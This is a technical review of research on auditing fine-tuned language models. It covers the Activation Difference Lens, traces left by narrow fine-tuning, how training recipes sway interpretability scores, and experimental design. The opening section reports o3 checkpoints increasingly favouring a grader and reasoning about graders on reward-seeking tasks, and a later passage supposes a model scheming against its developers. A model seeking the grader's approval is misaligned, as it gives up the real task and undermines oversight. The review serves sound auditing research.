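For coding style, they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did in all three pairs that included the grader, and the estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for each. Pairs without the grader changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to every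 preference in its documents.

These probabilities account for the limited number of responses but not for variation between training runs. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy for each combination of settings, and all the checkpoints came from a single reinforcement learning run. In a check on a smaller model, they trained one copy five times with different samples of documents, and its rate of comprehensions varied by only 4 to 6 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a difference of 78 points, although the five samples shared more than 80 per cent of their documents. The check can't show whether another reinforcement learning run would produce the same trend.

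### What else a new belief may change

On the early checkpoint, both versions of the honesty documents also had the unintended effect of reducing promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both discuss honesty at length. Comparing the copies removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both.

Document training also weakened the preferences it was supposed to measure. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b acted for the party they had learned to please in 67 to 72 per cent of test cases before document training and in 37 to 46 per cent afterwards, though they still clearly favoured that party. If document training weakens some models' preferences more than others', a difference in Δ may partly reflect that.

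Recall is a more serious problem for the trend in o3. Every checkpoint could state what the grader preferred when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often while working. On ten of the task sets, it mentioned them in about 11 per cent of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with 1 per cent for the early checkpoint. The pairs without the grader don't rule out recall as the cause. If a model hardly distinguishes users from leadership, better recall leaves that difference near zero but enlarges any existing preference for the grader.

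Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, and the trend remained. But this restriction left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten task sets, and none on several. Those few responses may also be unusual in other ways.

Reading thousands of documents about graders may also make a model think about graders in tasks where it otherwise wouldn't. Comparing the copies can't remove this effect, because each copy would follow its own version of the grader's preference, making their behavior differ more and increasing Δ. The method may therefore measure what a model does once it is thinking about the grader, but not how often it would think about the grader unprompted.

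In tests without the documents, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of responses to tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The documents therefore did not create the tendency, but the similar rates do not suggest that open reasoning about graders became more common during training.

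## Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves besides the planted property

Højmark and colleagues' documents may have led models to reason about graders in tasks where they otherwise wouldn't have. Similarly, after Slocum planted false facts with synthetic documents, the models sometimes mentioned those facts in conversations only loosely related to them. Cloud and Slocum (2025) report in *Narrow finetuning is different* that two colleagues applied the logit lens to these models and could read the false facts from the activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. Slocum had wanted to use the models as test cases for audits, but this made the audits too easy.

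In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a single subject shifts its activations even on unrelated text. Simple tools can often identify the subject from that shift.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares a fine-tuned model with its ancestor on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 passages of web text and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. If aⱼ(x) is the ancestor's activation at position j of passage x and bⱼ(x) is the fine-tuned model's, the average difference is

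δⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [bⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x)], with N = 10,000.

Averaging removes the changes that depend on the passage. If the differences on three passages are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average is (2, 0), the part that fine-tuning added to all three.

Minder and colleagues turned δ into words using the logit lens and, with better results, a Patchscope. The Patchscope's prompt is a short list that repeats each item, as in "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ. The model continues the pattern, so it tends to produce words that match the inserted activation. Words from the list can also appear in the answer, so they used three different lists and kept only the words that ranked highly with all of them.

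In the last step, steering, they added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answered ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that left the answers coherent. When they asked a steered model trained on false facts about cakes for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began what looked like a scientific document on cake baking. The Patchscope words for this model included "culinary" and "masterful". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "options".

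The logit lens decodes a direction from the middle of the network as if it meant the same thing there as at the end. A later paper, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), looks for backdoors and changes this decoding step. It first multiplies δ by a matrix of derivatives to estimate how adding δ in the middle would change the final activations, then decodes the result.

### What an agent learned from the trace

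Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. A language model, given the purpose of each fine-tuning, judged which of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to it. At the best of the five positions, typically 20 to 80 per cent were. Decoding either model's average activations alone gave far fewer relevant words.

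Minder and colleagues then gave the decoded words to an agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. The agent could ask both the fine-tuned model and its ancestor a limited number of questions. A chat-only agent received the unsteered answers and could ask up to 50 questions. Another language model graded each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a grade of at least 2 as identifying the broad objective.

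| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The last figure is odd, because the smallest nonzero share of 33 models is 3 per cent. It was presumably counted over individual runs, with five per model. The paper's claim that the lens made agents over 30 times better at finding specific details appears to be based on this figure. The exact ratio therefore means little, but the advantage is clearly large.

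Interpreting the words took little skill. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the agent with the lens and five questions identified the broad objective for 97 per cent of the models, while the chat-only agent with 50 questions did so for 12 per cent. The main exception to the lens's advantage was the secret-word models, which readily produced descriptions of their guessing game when questioned by the chat-only GPT-5 agent.

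### Earlier and broader training

An auditor may not have the model as it was just before fine-tuning, which in these experiments was usually a chat model. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for five false facts in two models, using the base model from before chat training. The difference now included everything that chat training had changed, but fine-tuning on documents about one subject still contributed more to the average difference than all of chat training did. The trace was weaker than in the original comparison, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

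Chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their ordinary chat versions and found no clear increase in relevant words over the baselines, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B. There, the grader accepted seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition".

"Relevant" is harder to define for chat training, though, because no word marks a model as a helpful assistant the way "cake" marks a dataset about cakes. The researchers also lacked the chat training data, so they gave the grader a general description instead. Their result shows that chat training leaves no comparably obvious topic, but it doesn't rule out a constant shift that is hard to put into words.

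Vision-language models show such a shift. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of Qwen2.5-VL adapted to biomedical images, food and satellite photographs. The decoded words were almost never relevant and steering had only a slight effect, perhaps because the training examples were less alike than in the other model organisms. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapted models from the same collection with the model they were fine-tuned from, and measured the size of the average difference instead of how readable it was. On a normalised scale, the difference averaged 0.265 with the correct image, 0.285 with a blank one and 0.282 with random noise. Fine-tuning therefore added a sizeable shift that hardly depended on the image.

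The shift may also harm performance. On MMStar, a general test of image understanding, the biomedical model's accuracy was 0.347, compared with 0.550 for its ancestor. Subtracting 0.6 times the shift at eight layers raised it to 0.457, recovering 54 per cent of the loss. But Zeng and colleagues chose the best of several strengths after seeing the scores, and with one seed, subtracting a random direction reached 0.467 at a different strength. Random directions averaged only 0.386 over three seeds. Subtracting the shift also recovered 58 to 77 per cent of the loss on three other tests, so luck on MMStar is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

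### The overfitting account

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by representing cakes on every input. Fine-tuning doesn't penalise this, because the data contain no text on other subjects, where it would make predictions worse. This kind of overfitting doesn't require the model to memorise any particular document.

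The account makes two predictions. Removing the trace should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test them, Minder and colleagues ran the ancestor and the fine-tuned model on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation b with

b̃ = b + [δ·(a − b) / ‖δ‖²] δ,

where a is the ancestor's activation. This gives b the ancestor's value along δ and leaves everything else alone. For example, if δ points along the first axis, a = (1, 3) and b = (5, 2), the new activation is (1, 2).

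To control for the damage that any such replacement might do, they also took the difference between the ancestor's activations at two random places in chat text, and repeated this 64 times. A random vector would have been too weak a control, because it may point in a direction the network hardly uses.

The first prediction held for all three models tested, with results averaged over three false facts. Replacing the component along δ increased the loss on the fine-tuning documents much more than the control replacements did. The second prediction held for two of the three models. The loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, by about as much as with the control directions.

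Minder and colleagues attribute the exception to how much fine-tuning changed Gemma's activations. If a fine-tuned model's activations have become very different from its ancestor's, inserting any part of the ancestor's activations may disrupt the model and hide a benefit from removing the trace. The control replacements did more damage in Gemma than in the other two models, which supports this explanation. Even so, only the other two models support the second prediction.

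Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using low-rank adapters made the trace slightly stronger, so the adapters do not explain it. With full fine-tuning, the experimenters could decode relevant words from the fine-tuned Gemma model alone. Continuing to train after the behaviour has stopped changing may mainly enlarge the trace. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the biomedical model for 10,000 steps, its sensitivity to images stopped falling within about the first 1,000, but the size of the shift then grew from 0.42 to 1.09.

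The account also suggests that a trace should be weak when representing the planted property on every input does little to improve the model's predictions. This might be the case for Wang and colleagues' models with clinical biases, which were trained only to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question. The Activation Difference Lens produced almost no relevant words for these models, even when they were trained without any unrelated data.

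The constant shift is only part of what fine-tuning changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in models trained to keep a secret word, prompts related to the guessing game moved the activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral prompts did.

### Mixing in ordinary text

If the trace appears because the training data cover only one subject, adding other text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added different amounts of ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents. They kept all the synthetic documents, so a weaker trace couldn't be due to training on fewer of them.

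| Planted documents to ordinary texts | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 : 0.1 | A much weaker trace, which fell to the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1 : 1 | No agent achieved an average grade above 2 |
| 1 : 2 | Steered answers were close to the baseline in all three models, but some of Qwen's decoded words were still relevant |

This also weakened the planting. Minder and colleagues measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of a true and a false account. The score fell noticeably in Llama and less in the other two models, so part of Llama's improvement may have come from learning the false facts less well. Training on fewer planted documents had the same drawback.

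In the models trained on bad advice, by contrast, mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the trace but left most of the misbehaviour in place. Enough of the trace remained for an agent with the lens to do better than a chat-only agent allowed 50 questions. Minder and colleagues also tried removing the difference vectors from the activations throughout fine-tuning, but a substantial trace formed anyway.

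Another method may still detect a trace that can't be read with the Activation Difference Lens, as Kocher and colleagues showed at a ratio of 1:2. A ratio of 1:1 hardly reduced the size of the shift in Zeng and colleagues' biomedical model. They made the shift 20 to 64 times smaller by penalizing the average difference during training. This might produce model organisms that are harder to read with the lens, but because the penalty applies only to the average, a model can still change in ways that vary from one input to another.

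Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted property. However, Szablewski and colleagues later found that mixing substantially reduced activation oracles' accuracy in only two of eight comparisons.

### Finding the topic without the behaviour

The grading rules behind the agent's 91 per cent success rate required much less than discovering what a model had been trained to do. For a model trained on false facts, naming the rough subject was enough for a grade of 2. In the rules' own example, "business strategy" would count for documents about why Mercedes had become more productive. For a model trained on bad medical advice, an agent could earn a 2 by answering "medicine" without noticing that the advice was bad.

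The cake documents recommended butter straight from the freezer, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract and an oven at 450°F. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the agent described a model fine-tuned for technical culinary instruction and received a score of 3. That description would fit a model trained on excellent recipes equally well. In early experiments, the researchers added the difference vector to the ancestor, and the ancestor also wrote scientific-sounding documents about cakes, but without the false facts. The vector apparently carried the subject and style more than the claims.

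The study had no control matched on topic and format, such as a model trained on 40,000 documents of correct baking advice in the same style, so it can't show how much of the agent's success depended on the planted falsehoods.

The formatting of training documents can also leave a trace. Kocher and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code, and grouped the words it favoured by which ones tended to rise together. One group concerned baking and another concerned code, but a third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor could correctly report this third group as a change in the model, although nobody had meant to plant it.

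Sometimes the trace does reveal the behaviour. The cat-loving model had trained only on lists of numbers, so "cat" and "kitty" could not have come from the subject of its training text. Without asking any questions, the agent identified this preference, and it also recognised something wrong with the training data or the resulting behaviour in three of the six models trained on bad advice. Researchers therefore have to check for each model whether an audit has found a topic or a behaviour.

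This affects the earlier tests of model diffing, because Kassem and colleagues' ten model organisms were of the same four types. A method that finds a "relevant" feature in such a model may succeed partly because a topic is active on almost every input. A property learned from varied data might be much harder to find.

### How narrow models differ from ordinary ones

Before the full study appeared, Cloud and Slocum had argued that narrow fine-tuning is a poor substitute for the training that AI companies use, for three main reasons. Narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour unspecified, so the model can develop oddities that broader training would have corrected. The data can also make one concept unusually salient, which is the problem the Activation Difference Lens exposed. Finally, they suspect that behaviour learned this way is easily lost when the context changes and carries over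 poorly to related tasks.

Cloud and Slocum see the main concern as salience for auditing games and underspecified behaviour for emergent misalignment. They suspect fragility in password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers use these models to study how much further training is needed to recover a hidden ability. One of the researchers who built them agreed with the criticism. In a toy comparison, hidden abilities were more fragile in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch. The researcher's best guess was that the published results underestimated the number of training examples needed by a factor of two to ten.

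Cloud and Slocum also argue for continuing to use narrow models. If researchers understand a phenomenon well enough, they can work out whether it should occur under other kinds of training. Their example is subliminal learning, whose mathematical explanation applies to any training that meets certain conditions. Some deployed models are also narrow, since companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and a readable trace of the topic is useful evidence when auditing one. Future misaligned models might also resemble today's model organisms. A model that schemes against its developers could have concepts related to scheming active during unrelated tasks, and a detector that relies on salience might then work.

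One commenter objected that every training method except pretraining on web text is narrow and has these same problems. The reply was that narrowness is a matter of degree, and that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower than the fine-tuning of frontier models. Minder and colleagues' comparison with chat training supports this reply for readable topics. Nobody has made a similar comparison for fragility across the model organisms that auditors use, so fragility remains a suspicion backed mainly by the toy experiment.

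## How the training recipe changes an interpretability method's score

Training the same language model on either synthetic documents or preference pairs can plant the same false facts about cakes, producing two models that state those facts equally often. If an interpretability method detects the facts in one model but misses them in the other, its score depends on the training recipe as well as the method. Szablewski and colleagues measured how large this dependence can be.

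### Three behaviours and seven recipes

They used seven recipes to plant each of three harmless behaviours: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. For the integrated recipe, they added or rewrote between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of the roughly 378,000 pairs in OLMo's preference stage, to imitate a behaviour that arises unintentionally during ordinary training. The other six recipes added the behaviour to a finished model by DPO, transcript distillation or synthetic document fine-tuning, each with the planted data alone or mixed in equal parts with unrelated data.

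Repeating this for the roughly one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 produced 42 models. Another 14 came from retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in different orders, and five more learned the submarine habit from newly generated data, for a total of 61.

Szablewski and colleagues tuned the runs until the models in each group expressed the behaviour about equally often, nearly all within 6 percentage points of the integrated model. The typical rate was about 30 per cent for the cake facts, 12 per cent for Italian food and 75 per cent for submarines, compared with 3, 3 and 21 per cent for the clean OLMo model.

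The recipes needed very different amounts of training to make models express the planted property equally. For the cake facts in OLMo, the run on unmixed documents used 960 examples and the run on mixed preference pairs used 13,504. Because recipes can differ in objective, text, learning rate and number of examples, a difference in results between two recipes can't be attributed to any one of these.

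The main tests used activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform an activation. All four were applied to the difference between a model's activations and its ancestor's. For activation oracles and steering, a language model that was not told the behaviour read the output and tried to identify the behaviour. For the two lenses, a judge that was told the behaviour picked out the words related to it, and the score was the share of the lens's probability on those words. As a check, the guessing model also received ordinary answers with no interpretability output. It recognised the submarine habit too easily from these answers in the OLMo models trained on documents, so Szablewski and colleagues excluded those models and their Gemma counterparts from the main results.

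### The spread at equal expression

The table gives the logit lens's results for ten of the OLMo models, using the best of three layers for each.

| Recipe | Submarines: expression | Submarines: lens | Italian food: expression | Italian food: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Later DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 12.9% | 1.9% |
| Later DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
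| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 11.3% | 0.1% |

Among models that bring up submarines about equally often, the lens's score varies twentyfold. The recipe with the highest submarine score has one of the lowest scores for Italian food. The integrated model's lead on Italian food is doubtful because its best score comes from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues describe the Italian-food scores as no higher than the noise floor. They estimated that floor by having each behaviour's judge score models with a different behaviour. At the second-to-last layer, though, the mixed DPO model scored 1.9 per cent and the transcript models about 0.01 per cent.

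With activation oracles, guesses were correct 41.1 per cent of the time on average for the trained models and 10.8 per cent for the integrated ones. With oracles and with steering, the integrated model had the lowest or second-lowest score in essentially every group. If behaviours in deployed models arise in a similar way, tests on ordinary model organisms make these tools look better than they are. The integrated recipe changes only one stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier to be even harder to detect.

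The source of the training text also mattered. Retraining five of the OLMo models on newly generated submarine data, to similar expression rates, generally made the behaviour harder to read. How much harder varied a lot, and the ranking of the recipes changed.

Sparse autoencoders performed too poorly to be included in the main comparison. On prompts unrelated to the behaviours, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise floor. Prompts about food or warfare produced more relevant features, but when the autoencoder was applied to a model's own activations, the unmodified Gemma also scored above the floor. Without that control, a feature for military topics might have been mistaken for evidence of the submarine habit.

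### Passing the behaviour to another model

Szablewski and colleagues then used the trained models as teachers for knowledge distillation, in which a clean model of the other architecture learned to imitate a teacher's answers to prompts about baking, food or warfare. Each combination of behaviour and architecture had eight teachers, one from each of the seven recipes and one that had the behaviour only as an instruction in its prompt. Each teacher taught two students, one of which also learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts. The experimenters again matched expression rates across the resulting 96 students.

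Activation oracles led to a correct guess in 16.3 per cent of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1 per cent for the trained models themselves. Students averaged 28.9 per cent when their teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7 per cent when it had learned from documents and 5.6 per cent when it had learned by DPO. Students of teachers with later DPO scored 6.0 per cent, even lower than the integrated models, which took far more resources to make.

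Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student instead learns from answers in its teacher's normal style. Dilution may also make students harder to read, because they trained on all of a teacher's answers to relevant prompts, whether or not the answers showed the behaviour. A teacher with the Italian-food preference showed it in only about one answer in eight or nine. An experimenter could test the effect of dilution by training a second group of students on only the answers that show the behaviour.

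Distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour from interpretability methods. Students of the prompted teachers were among the easiest to read, but some also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, up to 3.2 per cent of the time, which makes the comparison less fair. The teacher and student had different architectures in every pair, so the results may differ when they share one.

### Unrelated data, data order and the reference model

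Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the activation oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

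In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing weakened the trace, but the experiment did not hold the strength of the planted belief fixed. Szablewski and colleagues kept expression roughly fixed but let the training settings vary. For the Italian-food preference in OLMo, their mixed DPO run used 256 examples, while the unmixed run used 2,560 at a tenth of the learning rate, so a difference between those two models can't be attributed to mixing alone.

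The order of the training data made little difference to the scores. Three versions of each OLMo cake model, trained on the same data in different orders, had very similar scores under most recipes. But the cake facts were generally hard to detect, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. The submarine models would have been a better test because their scores differed so much between recipes, but there was only one run for each.

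Much of the tools' success depended on having the ancestor for comparison. In the last layer of the unmixed transcript model, the logit lens gave submarine words 68.7 per cent of its probability when applied to the difference between the model's activations and the ancestor's, but about 0.001 per cent when applied to the model's activations alone. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the tests with a different reference, an OLMo model that had gone through ordinary preference training. This model is a sham-trained control for the integrated models. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference, but the logit lens's results differed widely.

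### When the recipe damages the model

Wang and colleagues argue that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour but otherwise remain a plausible working model. Besides expression of the behaviour, they measure general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and conversational ability with MT-Bench. To check whether the model's output looks natural, they show a judge written solutions to school mathematics problems by the model and its ancestor, then ask which of the two wrote a new solution. Ideally, the judge is right half the time, as if guessing. They also measure the share of relevant words that the Activation Difference Lens produces.

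Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of *Pando*'s car-buying models, all trained by supervised fine-tuning to answer only yes or no. The models' conversation scores averaged 86 per cent of the ancestor's, and the judge recognised their written reasoning about 77 per cent of the time. They then retrained all 80 by DPO on the same decision rules, with the same kind of adapter and the same number of examples. The new models followed their rules at least 95 per cent of the time and had higher conversation scores, and the judge recognised their reasoning only about 55 per cent of the time.

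The logit lens tended to become more useful in retrained models that had gained more in knowledge and conversation. Changes in the four quality measures accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained (p = 0.0002). In one model, the brand "BMW" was usually decisive. After retraining, its average rank in the lens's output on typical refusals to buy rose from about 23rd to 8th, and the investigator's predictions improved from 56 to 76 per cent correct. Other tools didn't follow this pattern. Relevance patching tended to improve less where conversation had improved more, though that relationship wasn't significant after correcting for the nine methods tested.

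Comparing each model with its retrained version avoids mistaking the effect of the rule a model learned for the effect of damage to the model. Among the original 80 models, those with better general abilities seemed easier to investigate with most methods. But this was also true for an investigator who saw only ten of the model's yes-or-no decisions, and damage to the model can't affect what can be learned from those decisions. The explanation was that some models had learned simpler rules. A three-level decision tree may reduce to a single question if several branches lead to the same answer, and such a rule is both easier to guess and less damaging to learn. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for how well a single field could predict the decisions, none of the correlations remained significant.

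They also examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. The logit lens's score on a model's own activations had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's general knowledge and 0.61 with its conversational ability. Most of this reflects a difference between models trained with DPO and models trained with supervised fine-tuning. A randomly chosen DPO model beat a randomly chosen fine-tuned model with probability 0.90 on knowledge and 0.96 on the lens score, after adjusting for the behaviour. Because the models mostly fall into these two groups, they are weak evidence that ability itself makes a behaviour readable.

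The scores were also tiny. For submarines, related words received 0.07 to 0.09 per cent of the lens's probability in the DPO models and about 0.02 per cent in the transcript models. The most common of these in the DPO models' middle layer was the fragment "/sub", which could come from a file path. The comparison doesn't include the clean OLMo. If the clean model scores as high as the DPO models, they may outscore the transcript models because training changed them less, and the lens may not have detected the planted property at all.

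The ranking of recipes depends on whether the lens can subtract the ancestor's activations. The unmixed transcript model's submarine habit was the most readable with that subtraction and one of the least readable without it.

### Merging and the clinical biases

To reduce damage, Wang and colleagues merge the fine-tuned model with its ancestor by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ are the ancestor's weights, W₁ are the fine-tuned model's, and q is between 0 and 1. With a low-rank adapter, this amounts to multiplying the adapter's correction by q, so it requires no further training. In a model with a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same. At 0.6 it fell below the cut-off. Over the whole range tested, accuracy on ordinary medical questions rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the ancestor's.

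If weight changes affect activations roughly linearly, lowering q also shrinks the activation difference in proportion. An experimenter could use merging to weaken a trace while keeping the behaviour nearly constant, and see when a tool stops detecting the trace.

They planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B: the age bias, the bias towards diagnosing arthritis in women, and one towards giving Asian patients low doses. They varied the recipe and settings, used three seeds for each combination, and obtained 603 candidates. Of these, 163 met the cut-offs for expression with and without the trigger.

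Among the successful candidates, DPO preserved medical accuracy better than supervised fine-tuning for all three biases. Mixing in ordinary conversations made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the ancestor's in all six comparisons. Models trained only on the conversations, a kind of sham-trained control, showed much the same change, which suggests that the style of the conversations caused it. For example, one conversation dataset was full of bullet points, and models trained on it used bullet points in 11 per cent of their mathematical solutions, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ancestor.

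An AI agent then audited all 163 models. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Much of this difference came from what the models wrote. When they chose a biased answer, they openly used the patient's race in their written reasoning in 79 per cent of cases, sex in 44 per cent and age in 9 per cent. All three interpretability tools helped the agent find the race bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. In one case, a steered answer made an irrelevant mention of lithium, and the agent spent the entire audit on a theory about lithium without ever varying the patient's age.

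Models that kept more of their original abilities were sometimes easier to interpret and sometimes harder. For the race bias, models with higher medical accuracy tended to have more relevant words in the Jacobian lens's output (a rank correlation of 0.49). For the sex and age biases, models that were better at conversation tended to have fewer relevant words (−0.40 and −0.49). These abilities correlated more weakly with the agent's actual success, and only one of 60 correlations remained significant after correction. The 163 models also aren't independent, because 58 of them came from merging DPO models with the ancestor at different values of q.

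### Errors in both directions

Narrow training can make a test too easy or too hard. If the model represents cakes on every input, the test is easier for a tool that reads activation differences. If the training damages the model, the model may no longer write a sensible explanation when asked for one, or the logit lens may recover less information from it.

Both problems can occur in one set of models. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, reports that many released model organisms follow instructions less reliably than the models they were derived from and have less coherent preferences. Some also reveal their training data without being asked. In 18,584 completions from AuditBench's Qwen models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2 per cent mentioned the fictitious PRISM-4 or the invented organisation behind it. Of 300 such completions, 41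 per cent had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact, so an auditor could learn that behaviour just by collecting enough text.

The evidence of damage is weaker than the evidence of leaks. In the note's comments, one of AuditBench's developers said that the Qwen models had been trained in a format without reasoning, which probably accounts for their broken reasoning in these tests. The benchmark's main results come from Llama models. Another commenter objected that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought that the behaviours were too conspicuous for a good audit test, but that the models were not generally broken.

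Unrealistic training can make an interpretability method's score too high or too low, and the direction may depend on the method, so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

### A score in four parts

Let T_prs be a tool's score on a model with property p, trained with recipe r and seed s. It can be written as

T_prs = μ + α_p + β_r + γ_pr + ε_prs,

where μ is the tool's average score, α_p is how much easier or harder than average the property is to detect, and β_r is the same for the recipe. The interaction γ_pr covers combinations that are easier or harder than the property and the recipe would suggest separately, and ε_prs is the variation between seeds. In the submarine and Italian-food results, unmixed transcripts beat unmixed DPO for one behaviour and lost to it for the other. No rescaling of the scores can remove an interaction that changes the order.

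Each tool has its own set of these values, so the choice of recipe can change which tool looks better. Suppose two tools try to identify the fictitious kettle brand that a model recommends, with the following shares of correct guesses.

| Recipe | Tool A | Tool B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Transcripts | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| Preference pairs | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
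| Average | 0.55 | 0.52 | +0.03 |

A researcher who trains models only on documents will recommend tool A, and one who trains them only on preference pairs will recommend tool B. Both may have run enough seeds to be sure of their result, but neither can claim that the better tool in their experiment is better in general.

For a single property, let σ_R be the standard deviation of the scores between recipes and σ_S the standard deviation between seeds. If an experimenter tries R recipes with S seeds each, the variance of the average score is

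σ_R²/R + σ_S²/(RS).

If a method's score has a standard deviation of σ_R = 0.20 across recipes and σ_S = 0.05 across seeds within a recipe, ten runs of one recipe give a standard error of about 0.20, while one run of each of ten recipes gives about 0.065. Extra seeds reduce only the error from variation between seeds. This calculation treats the recipes as a random sample from those that matter, which is optimistic, since researchers choose recipes they know how to run and the training of deployed models may not resemble any of them.

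With only one seed per combination of property and recipe, the interaction between the two (γ_pr) and the variation specific to that run (ε_prs) always appear as a sum. If a model is hard to interpret, either could be the reason. Separating them requires training at least some combinations with more than one seed.

### A design that separates the parts

A good test would therefore train models on every combination of several properties and several recipes, and match how strongly the models express each property across recipes. It would also give each recipe its own sham-trained controls, repeat the training with different seeds, and report false alarms. The two studies did parts of this.

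| Requirement | Szablewski and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, clinical models |
|---|---|---|
| Properties crossed with recipes | 3 behaviours, 7 recipes, 2 starting models | 3 biases, 5 recipes, 1 starting model |
| Matched expression | Mostly within 6 points | Cut-offs only |
| Sham-trained controls | Ordinary preference-trained models, used as a reference | Models trained only on conversations, used to study writing style |
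| Repeated seeds | Data order only, for the cake facts in OLMo | Three seeds for every setting |
| False alarms on clean models | Not reported for the main tools | Not reported |

The last row is the largest gap. Szablewski and colleagues checked whether a judge would accept guesses about a model with a different behaviour. This happened at most about 6 per cent of the time at one layer and never at the other. The check shows that the judges rarely credit the wrong answer, but it doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Wang and colleagues' agent was allowed to call a model clean, but every model in its audits had a planted bias.

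Training the missing models needn't take much compute at this size. An integrated run took four H100 processors about four hours, or 16 processor-hours, and each of the other runs took one A100 about half an hour. An experiment with one starting model, three behaviours, seven recipes and three seeds would have 63 treated models. The 54 that don't use the integrated recipe would each get a sham-trained control with the same settings. The nine integrated models could share three controls, one per seed, if their settings are the same. Training all 120 models would take about 192 H100-hours and 54 A100-hours, compared with an estimated 192 and 62 for Szablewski and colleagues' whole project.

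Matching expression adds to this, because many runs miss the target. Wang and colleagues trained 288 clinical models, not counting merged ones, to get 105 that met their cut-offs, or about 2.7 runs per success. Testing also costs money. Szablewski and colleagues collected 240 guesses per model for activation oracles. At that rate, 120 models would require 28,800 guesses, each with two verdicts from a judge. The experimenter would then have 57 controls for counting false alarms. Even if a tool raised none, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5 per cent.

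Matching expression at a single level also doesn't show how detection depends on the strength of the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues found that more strongly expressed behaviours tended to be easier to detect, but they were comparing different behaviours, so strength alone may not explain the result. They recommend training each behaviour at several levels of strength. Merging adapters would provide some of those levels without new training runs, but experimenters would need to treat all the versions from one run as repeated measurements of a single model.
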